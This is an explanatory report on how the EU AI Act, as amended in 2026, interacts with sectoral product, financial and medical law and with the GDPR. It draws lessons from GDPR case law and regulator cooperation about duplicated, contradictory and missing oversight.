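# Cross-cutting AI law and sector regulators: duplicated, contradictory and missing oversight

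## What are cross-cutting and sector-specific AI rules, and how do they meet?

Two kinds of law govern artificial intelligence. A horizontal law applies to a technology or an activity in every sector. Examples are the European Union's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the use of personal data by organisations as different as shops, hospitals and ministries. A sectoral law applies to one industry or type of product, whatever technology it uses, and a specialised regulator enforces it. The EU has sectoral laws for many industries and products, such as medical devices, banks, cars, aircraft, lifts and toys.

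A single AI system often falls under both cross-cutting and sector-specific rules. Many of these overlaps are harmless because the two laws deal with different matters. Others cause duplication, where two regimes require the same thing, as when a manufacturer has to analyse one hazard twice, in separate files for separate authorities. A contradiction arises when nobody can comply with both regimes, for example if one law requires a bank to erase data about its customers' ethnicity and another requires it to use that data to test a model for bias. A gap arises when no regime effectively covers a risk, for example if a legislature removes factory robots from its AI law and nobody adds AI rules to the law on machines.

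The factory-robot case resembles what the European Union (EU) has done. In July 2026 the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the EU's AI Act, moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope. To avoid a "legal gap", in the words of its recitals, lawmakers required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to write matching AI requirements into machinery law. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

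### The AI Act in outline

The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It imposes few or no duties for most of these systems, with heavier rules for certain practices, systems and models.

The Act bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists nine, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

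High-risk AI systems are legal but subject to the AI Act's heaviest duties. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidation of the amended text, sets out in full the two routes by which a system can become high-risk. Under the product route, in Article 6(1), a system must meet two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, meaning a part that serves to reduce risks to health, safety or property or whose failure endangers them. The product law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, but apply to Section B products, such as cars and now machinery, only through those products' own laws.

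The other route, through Article 6(2) and Annex III, depends on how a system is used. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A provider can avoid the high-risk label by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but it must document that judgment and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption.

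On both routes the test is the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The result therefore depends a good deal on what a company writes about its own product.

Transparency duties under Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

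The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into other systems. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

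### What a high-risk system must have

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements at the centre of most arguments about overlap. In plain words, they are these:

- Article 9: run a risk management process for the system's whole life, covering health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system against measures chosen beforehand.
- Article 10: use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and look for harmful bias and correct it.
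- Article 11: write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date.
- Article 12: build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- Article 13: give users instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks.
- Article 14: design the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it.
- Article 15: reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it.

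Several of these have counterparts in older sectoral law, and the Act lets companies combine some of the work. Under Article 9(10), a provider may include the AI risk process in one that other EU law already requires. Under Article 11(2), the maker of a medical device or a lift draws up one technical file for both the Act and the sectoral law.

Whether duplication remains after that is debatable, and lawmakers did not take a single position. In recital 37 of the amendment, the European Union says the Act complements the requirements of product law "without duplicating them", because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. In recital 42, it accepts that the Act and the machinery rules "might lead to overlaps". Both can be true, because two laws can address different risks and still make one company run two assessments. How much duplication someone finds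 therefore depends heavily on whether they count risks or procedures.

### Who does what

The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. Providers are responsible for nearly all the requirements above. A deployer uses the system professionally and has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

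One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as a bank is when it builds a model for its own use. A deployer can also become a provider. If an employer adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the chatbot now has an Annex III purpose, and the employer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself. Biometric systems can need a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to make such checks. For Section A products, the AI check is part of the assessment required by the product's own law, which a notified body often carries out. Once a system is on the market, a public body called a market surveillance authority is responsible for checking it and enforcing the rules.

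Harmonised standards connect these steps. A provider that follows one of these European technical standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This matters because the Act's wording is broad. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so without a standard the provider has to work out what is appropriate and defend its answer.

### Three systems, several laws

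One example is an X-ray triage tool, which analyzes chest X-rays and moves the urgent ones to the top of a radiologist's queue. The company that sells it is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The tool is a medical device, so the EU's Medical Devices Regulation governs it. That regulation is on the Section A list, so the tool is also a high-risk AI system if the regulation requires a notified body to assess it. The GDPR also applies because X-rays of identifiable patients are health data.

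The tool could also be high-risk by a second route, because Annex III includes triage systems for emergency patients and a hospital might use the software for that. If both routes apply, the amendment requires the assessment procedure in the product law. Article 113, which sets the starting dates, has no equivalent rule for choosing between the two routes' dates, which are eight months apart.

A bank's credit-scoring model is classed as high-risk by the other route, Annex III, which covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. Because scoring a person's finances normally involves profiling, the bank would struggle to argue that its model is harmless. No notified body is involved. Financial supervisors already oversee the bank's governance, so the Act lets it meet most of the duty to run a quality management system by complying with the governance rules of financial-services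 law, as Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows. The bank must still meet the AI-specific parts of that duty, which cover risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting.

The model also uses personal data, and here the Act works differently. It leaves the GDPR in force, with narrow exceptions. Lawmakers anticipated the contradiction in the example of the bank and its ethnicity data, and wrote one of these exceptions to address it. Article 4a of the amendment, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), permits providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where bias detection strictly requires it. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

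A general-purpose chatbot belongs to no particular sector. Suppose a company builds one on its own model and offers it to the public for any task. The Act's bans, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models all apply, and the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, supervises the chatbot under the Act. The GDPR and consumer law apply too. If the chatbot is part of a very large online platform or search engine, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, also applies. The high-risk duties do not apply unless someone gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose. A user may ask it to interpret an X-ray or judge whether a friend is creditworthy, but such questions do not by themselves make it a medical device or a credit-scoring system.

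### The 2026 amendment and the dates now in force

Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I systems a year later. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those dates. In the recitals, the European Union attributes the change to late technical standards and to member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act relies on. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the old dates would have raised companies' costs without justification.

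The record on standards supports them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a new one of August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

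The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Another delay in the standards will not automatically postpone these dates. Most of the other dates did not change.

| Rules | Original start | Start now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 |
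| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged; generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even then, a high-risk system that is on the market before the date the duties start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under recital 39, one unit lawfully sold before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. So a company that launches its X-ray tool in early 2028 can keep selling the unchanged version after August without meeting Articles 9 to 15. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

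As of December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to anyone, so no authority can penalise a company for breaching them. Regulators do enforce the GDPR, medical-device law and financial-services law. So far, the evidence about how the high-risk duties interact with those laws concerns preparation rather than enforcement. It consists of readings of the legal texts, cost estimates, surveys of companies, and the state of the standards and authorities.

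## What happened when the GDPR met sector regulators?

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, and no other cross-cutting digital law in the EU has a comparable record of operating alongside sector laws. Courts and regulators have dealt with enough conflicts between the GDPR and sector laws to show how these conflicts tend to end.

Under the GDPR, every organisation that uses personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The basis can be the person's consent, or that the use is necessary for a contract, a legal obligation or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. National data protection authorities enforce the law and sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidelines and settles disputes between them.

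Sectoral laws often govern the same data as the GDPR, and usually neither text ranks one law above the other. The EU's newer digital laws state only that they apply "without prejudice" to the GDPR. In *Without Prejudice to What?* (2026), Wünschelbaum, an adviser at Hamburg's data protection authority writing in a personal capacity, points out that this phrase stops the newer and more specific law from overriding the GDPR. It does not explain how both can govern the same data, so someone has to work that out for each pair of laws.

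### Competition: the Facebook case

In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Facebook's terms of use. Facebook was combining its users' data with data from Instagram and from outside apps and websites. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024), users could either accept an almost limitless combination of data or stay off the network.

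German competition law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and the GDPR requires a legal basis for combining data. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, found Facebook's terms abusive because they broke the GDPR. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, challenged the decision. If a competition authority could interpret the GDPR, it might condemn terms that a data protection authority had accepted, and Meta's main data protection authority was in Ireland, not Germany.

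A court in Düsseldorf put the question to the EU's top court, the CJEU, which answered in July 2023 (case C-252/21). A competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse. But it must respect the duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the EU Treaty, which obliges authorities to help each other carry out EU law. The Court turned that general duty into fairly concrete instructions:

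- If a data protection authority has already ruled on the same or similar terms, the competition authority cannot depart from that ruling. It can still draw its own conclusions under competition law.
- If the scope of the ruling is unclear, or a data protection authority is examining the terms at the same time, the competition authority must consult it and may have to wait. It must also consult if no data protection authority has acted and it believes the terms break the GDPR.
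- The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time. If it does not, the competition authority may continue alone.

In late 2018, the Bundeskartellamt consulted the German federal, Hamburg and Irish data protection authorities before it acted. None was investigating the same facts, and none objected.

*Addressing the Interplay Between Competition Law and Data Protection Law* (Parona, 2024) describes the judgment as a shift from treating the two fields as separate to treating them as complementary. While the appeal was pending, Meta introduced an accounts centre where people could choose whether to link their Facebook and Instagram accounts. In October 2024, more than five and a half years after the prohibition, the Bundeskartellamt accepted this and other measures as sufficient, and Meta withdrew its appeal (Bundeskartellamt, *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook*).

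### Payments: one phrase with two meanings

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, opened bank accounts to outside apps that show people their spending or start payments for them. Article 94(2) allows payment companies to access, process and keep personal data only with the user's "explicit consent". The GDPR also uses this term, mainly for sensitive data such as health records.

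The shared wording caused trouble because the GDPR sets strict conditions for consent. People can withdraw it at any time, and accepting a contract does not count as giving it. But a payment app cannot work without the customer's data. If the directive meant the GDPR's kind of consent, each payment contract would depend on a second agreement that the customer could cancel separately.

The data protection authorities answered in the EDPB's *Guidelines 06/2020 on the interplay of the Second Payment Services Directive* (2020). The legal basis for running the service is normally the contract. The directive's explicit consent is an extra requirement "of a contractual nature". The company must tell customers which data it will use and for what, in clauses separate from the rest of the contract, and customers must expressly accept those clauses. The bank that gives the app access to the account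 relies on a different basis, its legal obligation to do so.

This removed the contradiction, but companies still have to meet two sets of conditions. Each law also filled gaps in the other. The GDPR sometimes lets a company reuse data for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. The payment directive forbids these apps to use data for anything except the requested service, so the EDPB concluded that compatibility cannot justify reuse in this sector. An app can reuse the data only with the customer's GDPR consent or under another law, such as the rules against money laundering. The GDPR, in turn, protects people who have no contract with the app. If a friend sends money to someone who uses a budgeting app, the app sees the friend's account number. The EDPB calls this "silent party data" and accepts that an app may have a legitimate interest in processing it, within limits.

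Member states had to apply the payment directive from January 2018. The board outlined its view in a letter that July, but adopted the final guidelines only in December 2020. For almost three years, companies ran services under both laws without a settled interpretation of a basic term. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and they came from a data protection body, while financial authorities supervise the payment companies.

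Lawmakers can fix a clash of vocabulary more cleanly by changing the word. In its 2023 proposal for a successor to the directive, the Commission replaced "explicit consent" with "permission". *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the new payment laws by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. Most of the new rules will apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor (*Ue: adottato quadro servizi di pagamento*, 2026). So the old wording will probably matter until at least mid-2028.

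### Clinical trials: consent to treatment and consent to data use

Medical research had the same problem in a more serious form. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 requires informed consent from anyone who takes part in a trial. That rule comes from medical ethics and protects people from experiments they have not agreed to. This consent is separate from consent to data use under the GDPR, but the two were easy to confuse.

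The two laws differ when a participant withdraws consent. Under Article 28(3) of the trials regulation, researchers can keep using data they collected before the withdrawal. Under the GDPR, an organisation that relies on consent must stop using the data after the withdrawal, and generally has to erase the data if it has no other legal basis. A sponsor that erased the records of everyone who left would lose evidence about side effects, which are often why people leave. It would also break its duty to keep the trial's master file for 25 years.

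The Commission's health department drafted an explanation and asked the EDPB for its view. In Opinion 3/2019, the board treated the two consents as separate. For safety reporting and record-keeping, the legal basis is the sponsor's legal obligation. For research, the sponsor can choose among consent, a task in the public interest and legitimate interest. Health data also need a further justification under Article 9. The board warned that consent will often be the wrong choice, because GDPR consent must be free and a sick patient may not feel able to refuse a hospital.

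The board gave this answer in January 2019, three years before the trials regulation began to apply, so sponsors had time to rewrite their forms. Rules can still differ across Europe because Article 9(4) of the GDPR lets member states add conditions for health and genetic data. A trial in several countries may therefore still need different paperwork in each.

### Cookies: a way around the lead authority

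The laws on cookies differ more in who may enforce them than in what they require. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on privacy in electronic communications, requires consent before a website stores non-essential cookies on someone's device. The GDPR defines that consent and governs what the company then does with the personal data.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with a lead authority, the data protection authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. Ireland's authority leads for Google and Meta, and Luxembourg's for Amazon. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They can object, and if the lead authority does not accept a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board decides. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how fast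 the lead authority works.

The ePrivacy Directive has no equivalent of the GDPR's one-stop shop. In December 2020 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million for placing advertising cookies without consent. Both companies objected that the CNIL had bypassed the lead authority. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected the argument in 2022 because the CNIL had applied the French version of the ePrivacy rules, which the one-stop shop does not cover. The CNIL later imposed larger cookie fines, including €325 million on Google in 2025 in a decision that also covered advertisements in Gmail.

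The overlap helped enforcement because a national authority could act against a foreign company without waiting for a regulator abroad. But it also removed part of the benefit to companies of having one regulator. The same authority can have a secondary role when it objects to a company's profiling and sole charge when it examines the cookies that supply data for the profile.

The overlap between the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive is one of the few for which the legislature wrote a priority rule. Article 95 of the GDPR bars extra duties where the Directive already sets specific ones with the same objective. In 2025 the Court of Justice applied Article 95 to marketing emails in *Inteligo Media* (C-654/23). Wünschelbaum reads the judgment to mean that the GDPR's legal bases are not available at all for processing that the Directive's specific rules cover. A company that satisfies the ePrivacy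 rule on such emails does not need a second justification under the GDPR. A priority rule prevents duplication only if the more specific law covers the activity.

### Credit scores: a gap between two companies

Consumer-credit law requires lenders to check whether a borrower can repay. Many buy a score from a credit agency, such as Germany's SCHUFA. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone.

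A woman in Germany was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The company outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. On that view, nobody owed her a real explanation, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

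In December 2023 the Court closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (C-634/21). The credit agency then falls under Article 22 and needs one of that article's exceptions. The judges also doubted that Germany's provision on scoring was compatible with the GDPR, but left the German court to examine it. An agency can still argue that a particular lender gives its score little weight.

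The trade-secret defence came up again in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough. If the company believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. Austrian law could not impose a blanket ban on such requests.

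The Court relied on a sectoral rule to apply the GDPR in a separate pair of SCHUFA cases (C-26/22 and C-64/22), decided on the same day as the ruling on scores. Germany deletes the record of a bankrupt's debt discharge from its public insolvency register after six months, so that people can start again. SCHUFA kept the information for three years. The Court held that a private agency cannot keep it longer than the public register does. Wünschelbaum cites the ruling as an example of sectoral law supplying the value judgment when authorities balance interests under the GDPR.

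### How data protection authorities became the first AI regulators

When chatbots became popular, the EU had no AI regulator, but data protection authorities already had investigators and could stop data processing and fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act against ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so it had no lead authority and any national authority could act against it.

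The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes it as the first generative-AI fine under the GDPR. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not told people enough about how it used their data. It also ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign.

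By then OpenAI had set up an Irish company, which made Ireland's authority its lead regulator. The Garante sent the file to Dublin for any continuing infringements but believed it could still punish the earlier ones itself. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled both the fine and the campaign order on 18 March 2026. The court's reasons appeared on 28 May. The trade news site PPC Land reports that the court held that Italy had no competence to judge OpenAI, and did not clear the company. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the annulment, interprets the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision, but the court's reasons do not support that reading.

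Three years after the first order, no court had decided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data. The outcome also lets companies from outside the EU change regulators mid-case. That is troubling, although it follows from the logic of the one-stop shop. The EDPB had advised in Opinion 8/2019 that the lead role can move to another authority until there is a final decision.

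The episode is better evidence that the GDPR can change AI companies' products than that it can punish the companies. The 2023 order led to new notices and controls within weeks, before any court had tested its legality. The Garante has used the same powers against other chatbots. In 2025 it fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million and ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

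This work competes for resources with the authorities' other duties. After a meeting in Dublin in July 2026, the board reported in *EDPB calls for legal basis for cross-regulatory information sharing* (2026) that complaints were growing in number and complexity, partly because of AI, and were straining already scarce resources.

### From lawsuits to joint guidelines

Regulators now try to settle overlaps before a case reaches court. The most ambitious attempt concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers". Its Article 5(2) resembles the Facebook decision turned into legislation. A gatekeeper needs consent before it combines personal data across its services, and cannot rely instead on a contract or a legitimate interest, as the GDPR can allow.

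The Commission enforces the DMA and national authorities enforce the GDPR, so they need to interpret "consent" in the same way. In October 2025 the Commission and the EDPB published their first joint guidelines in draft. The draft covers consent, app distribution, data portability, access to data and messaging between rival services. More than 100 organisations and individuals commented, and the European Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the final text. In early December 2026 the EDPB's website still had only the draft. The Commission had already fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 under Article 5(2) of the DMA for making users choose between paying and consenting to having their data combined.

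The Commission and the board cooperated in a case about Google. Under the DMA, Google's parent company Alphabet must share search data with competing search engines, after anonymising the personal data of the people who searched. More thorough anonymisation may make the data less useful to a competitor. In April 2026 the Commission asked the board to comment on its draft measures. Talus (2026), the board's chair, replied within three weeks with suggestions, and cautioned that measures acceptable in this case might not amount to anonymisation elsewhere.

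The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wrote its own guidelines on the Digital Services Act and adopted the final version in September 2026. In most places, it treats the Digital Services Act and the GDPR as cumulative. For example, the Digital Services Act bans advertisements that platforms target by profiling people's sensitive data, and *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explains that the ban applies even if a platform has a valid legal basis under the GDPR. The board also accepts that the duty to protect minors can justify some processing of personal data, but advises platforms against age checks that identify users or permanently store their age.

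The Facebook judgment obliges authorities to consult each other, but in July 2026 the EDPB was still asking the Commission to propose a legal basis for regulators in different fields to exchange confidential information. It wrote to the Commission about this again in November. On 2 December it published its *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements* (2026), which authorities can adapt to organise their cooperation. Such an agreement cannot lift a statutory duty of secrecy.

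### Which lessons carry over to the AI Act

The duty to consult carries over most directly to the AI Act because it comes from the EU Treaty and does not depend on the GDPR. A bank supervisor or medical-device authority that has to interpret the AI Act should therefore expect courts to apply similar reasoning. A commentary in *European Papers*, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, suggests that this reasoning could extend to the European Commission, and so to the AI Office.

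Article 2(7) of the AI Act also uses the "without prejudice" formula, which leaves it unclear how the Act and the GDPR combine. The EDPB and the AI Office have been preparing joint guidelines on that question, according to the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting*. The record on payments and the DMA suggests that such guidance can arrive years after the duties it explains. Clinical trials were the exception, because a Commission department asked the question before the law applied. Lawmakers have now postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, so regulators again have time to address the question before those duties apply.

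Other parts of the GDPR's experience are a poor guide to the AI Act, which is built as product-safety law. The GDPR mostly governs what an organisation does with data, and a company can start processing without anyone's approval. Authorities and courts reconcile it with other laws afterwards, by interpreting open terms such as "legitimate interest". Under the AI Act, the conformity assessment comes before any sale. An unanswered question about how two laws combine can therefore delay the launch of a medical device, whereas it is merely awkward for a payment app that is already running. More of the work of reconciling the laws has to happen in advance, through harmonised standards and shared technical files.

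The jurisdiction problem will also be different under the AI Act. The market surveillance authority of a country where a product is on sale can examine it, wherever the maker has its headquarters. A company could not avoid an Italian investigation of a high-risk system merely by opening an office in Dublin. The exception is systems that the Act assigns to the AI Office, which handles those cases centrally from the start.

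The credit-score rulings point to a weakness in the AI Act. Both cases began when a person who had been refused something used the GDPR's rights of access and complaint to reach a court. The AI Act gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation from the deployer. But most of its duties are between companies and authorities, and it does not itself provide a right to compensation. Conflicts between the AI Act and sectoral law may therefore reach judges less often, and the people who wrote the standards and guidelines may settle them more often than they did under the GDPR.

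## How does the AI Act fit with product-safety law?

The AI Act's high-risk rules follow the model of EU product-safety law, so a company can combine the two more easily than it can combine either with the GDPR. Like providers of high-risk AI, makers of lifts, toys and gas boilers have to demonstrate compliance before sale and then put the CE mark on the product. This shared design also makes duplication likely, since both laws require a company to produce the same kind of evidence before it sells the same product.

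### The two lists in Annex I

Since the 2026 amendment, Section A of Annex I has contained eleven product laws and Section B nine.

| | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Main products | Toys, recreational boats, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, diagnostic tests | Cars, motorcycles, tractors, trains, ships' equipment, civil aviation, aviation security and, since July 2026, machinery |
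| Articles 9 to 15 | Apply directly from 2 August 2028 | Apply only as far as the Commission writes them into the product's own law |
| Check before sale | The product law's procedure, with the AI requirements added | The product law's procedure alone |

For high-risk AI in a Section B product, Article 2(2) applies only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article that lets member states permit real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend the sectoral laws. A carmaker therefore has no duties under Articles 9 to 15 until the Commission puts equivalents into vehicle law. The Act's sandboxes, in which companies test products under an authority's supervision, become available once the sectoral law contains the AI requirements.

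The lists can separate products in odd ways. EU law regulates lifts separately but treats escalators as machinery. Suppose a manufacturer fits the same AI camera to both, to stop them when someone falls, and both cameras count as high-risk. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to the lift's camera but not to the escalator's.

Not every product containing AI on the Section A list is high-risk. The amendment excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of radio interference or spectrum use, and it narrows the definition of a safety component. In draft guidelines on classification, the Commission also resisted pressure to read the high-risk category broadly, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*.

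### One file and one assessment

The manufacturer of that lift can use several provisions to avoid doing the same work twice. Article 8(2) lets it add the AI tests and documents to the technical file it already keeps for lift law. Article 9(10) lets it analyse the camera's failures within the risk assessment it already makes for the doors and brakes. If lift law requires it to run a quality management system, Article 17(3) lets it extend that system to cover the AI. Under Article 43(3), one conformity assessment, done under the lift-law procedure, covers both laws.

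These provisions merge procedures but leave the requirements in place. The company still has to check whether its camera recognises children and wheelchair users as reliably as other passengers, and record how it chose its training data. It also has to judge how much merging is "appropriate", a word the Act does not define. The Commission must publish guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties begin.

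The 2026 amendment slightly expanded the single assessment. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU presented one change to Article 43(3) as a "technical correction". It requires the assessor to examine the manufacturer's quality management system for AI as well as the product. This may well be sensible, but it adds work for companies that expected a simplification law to reduce it.

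On cybersecurity, the AI Act comes closest to accepting another law's evidence in place of its own. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and lawmakers repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, which are also in Article 15, and it does not help makers of medical devices, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes their products.

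### Notified bodies and missing standards

A single assessment requires an assessor who understands both the product and the AI. Notified bodies must obtain a designation under the AI Act in addition to the one they hold under product law, and Article 28(8) is meant to shorten that process. A body submits one application, the authorities examine it once, and the designation covers every Section A law under which the body already works. However, this combined procedure is available only if the product law provides for one.

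Applicants must also specify which kinds of AI they can assess, using a list of codes in the new Annex XIV. For example, the codes separate systems that process images from those that process text, and put generative AI in a separate category. AI agents fall under "other emerging AI technologies". A body could therefore have authority to assess a lift whose AI processes camera images but not one whose controls rely on a generative model. This should prevent bodies from assessing technology they aren't qualified to assess, but it also means that a count of designated bodies will overstate how many can assess a particular product.

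Lawmakers added a temporary arrangement for bodies that do not yet have the new designation. A body notified under a Section A law may assess AI systems if its existing notification covered the AI Act's main tests of independence and competence, which include having staff who know AI. Article 43(3) requires the body to apply for the full designation by 28 January 2028 but does not end its power to assess on that date. Recital 18, however, describes the power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for products begin. On that reading, a body still waiting in spring 2028 could not certify AI products just when manufacturers most needed certificates. Recitals cannot override a law's articles, so the reading that lets the power continue seems stronger, but the Commission would do well to settle the point early.

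Late standards make the shortage of assessors worse. Toy law, among others, lets a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards for all the relevant risks. The amendment confirms that a high-risk AI component does not by itself remove this option. But Article 43(3) allows it only if the manufacturer has also followed harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. No such set exists. The one standard the European Parliament lists as published covers quality management, which falls under Article 17. Unless the others are published in time, companies that normally assess their own products will have to wait for a notified body to do it.

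The amended Article 40(2) also obliges the Commission to ask the European standards bodies, "without undue delay", for joint standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together. A lift engineer could then work from one document. But the joint standards are supposed to build on the published AI standards, so they will probably be published last, and the text sets no date for them.

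### Cancelling duties under Article 2(13)

The provisions on shared files and assessments let a manufacturer meet two sets of duties together. Article 2(13), which the amendment added, allows the Commission to cancel or limit some AI Act duties for Section A products. It has two conditions:

- The product law must contain requirements that protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act duty in question.
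- Limiting the duty must not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act.

The power covers Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the system, and Articles 17 to 25, which set duties for providers, importers, distributors and suppliers, such as keeping documents and correcting faults. The Commission cannot use the power to limit deployers' duties under Article 26 or the reporting of serious incidents under Article 73.

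The first condition will probably be easiest to meet for procedural duties. Many product laws already require a technical file, so the Commission could compare it with the file the AI Act requires and drop what appears in both. Article 10 is harder because it requires a search for bias that could lead to discrimination. Section A laws deal mainly with injuries, and a law that never mentions discrimination can hardly protect against it equally well. If the Commission applies its conditions strictly, Article 2(13) will remove duplicate paperwork but not the duties specific to AI.

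The Commission must adopt these rules by 2 August 2027. The wording is slightly awkward because it requires the Commission to act but permits limits only where equivalent protection exists, and it doesn't say what happens if the Commission finds none. The deadline is one day after the deadline for the guidelines on merging procedures, so manufacturers may learn in the same week which duties they can merge and which they no longer have to follow.

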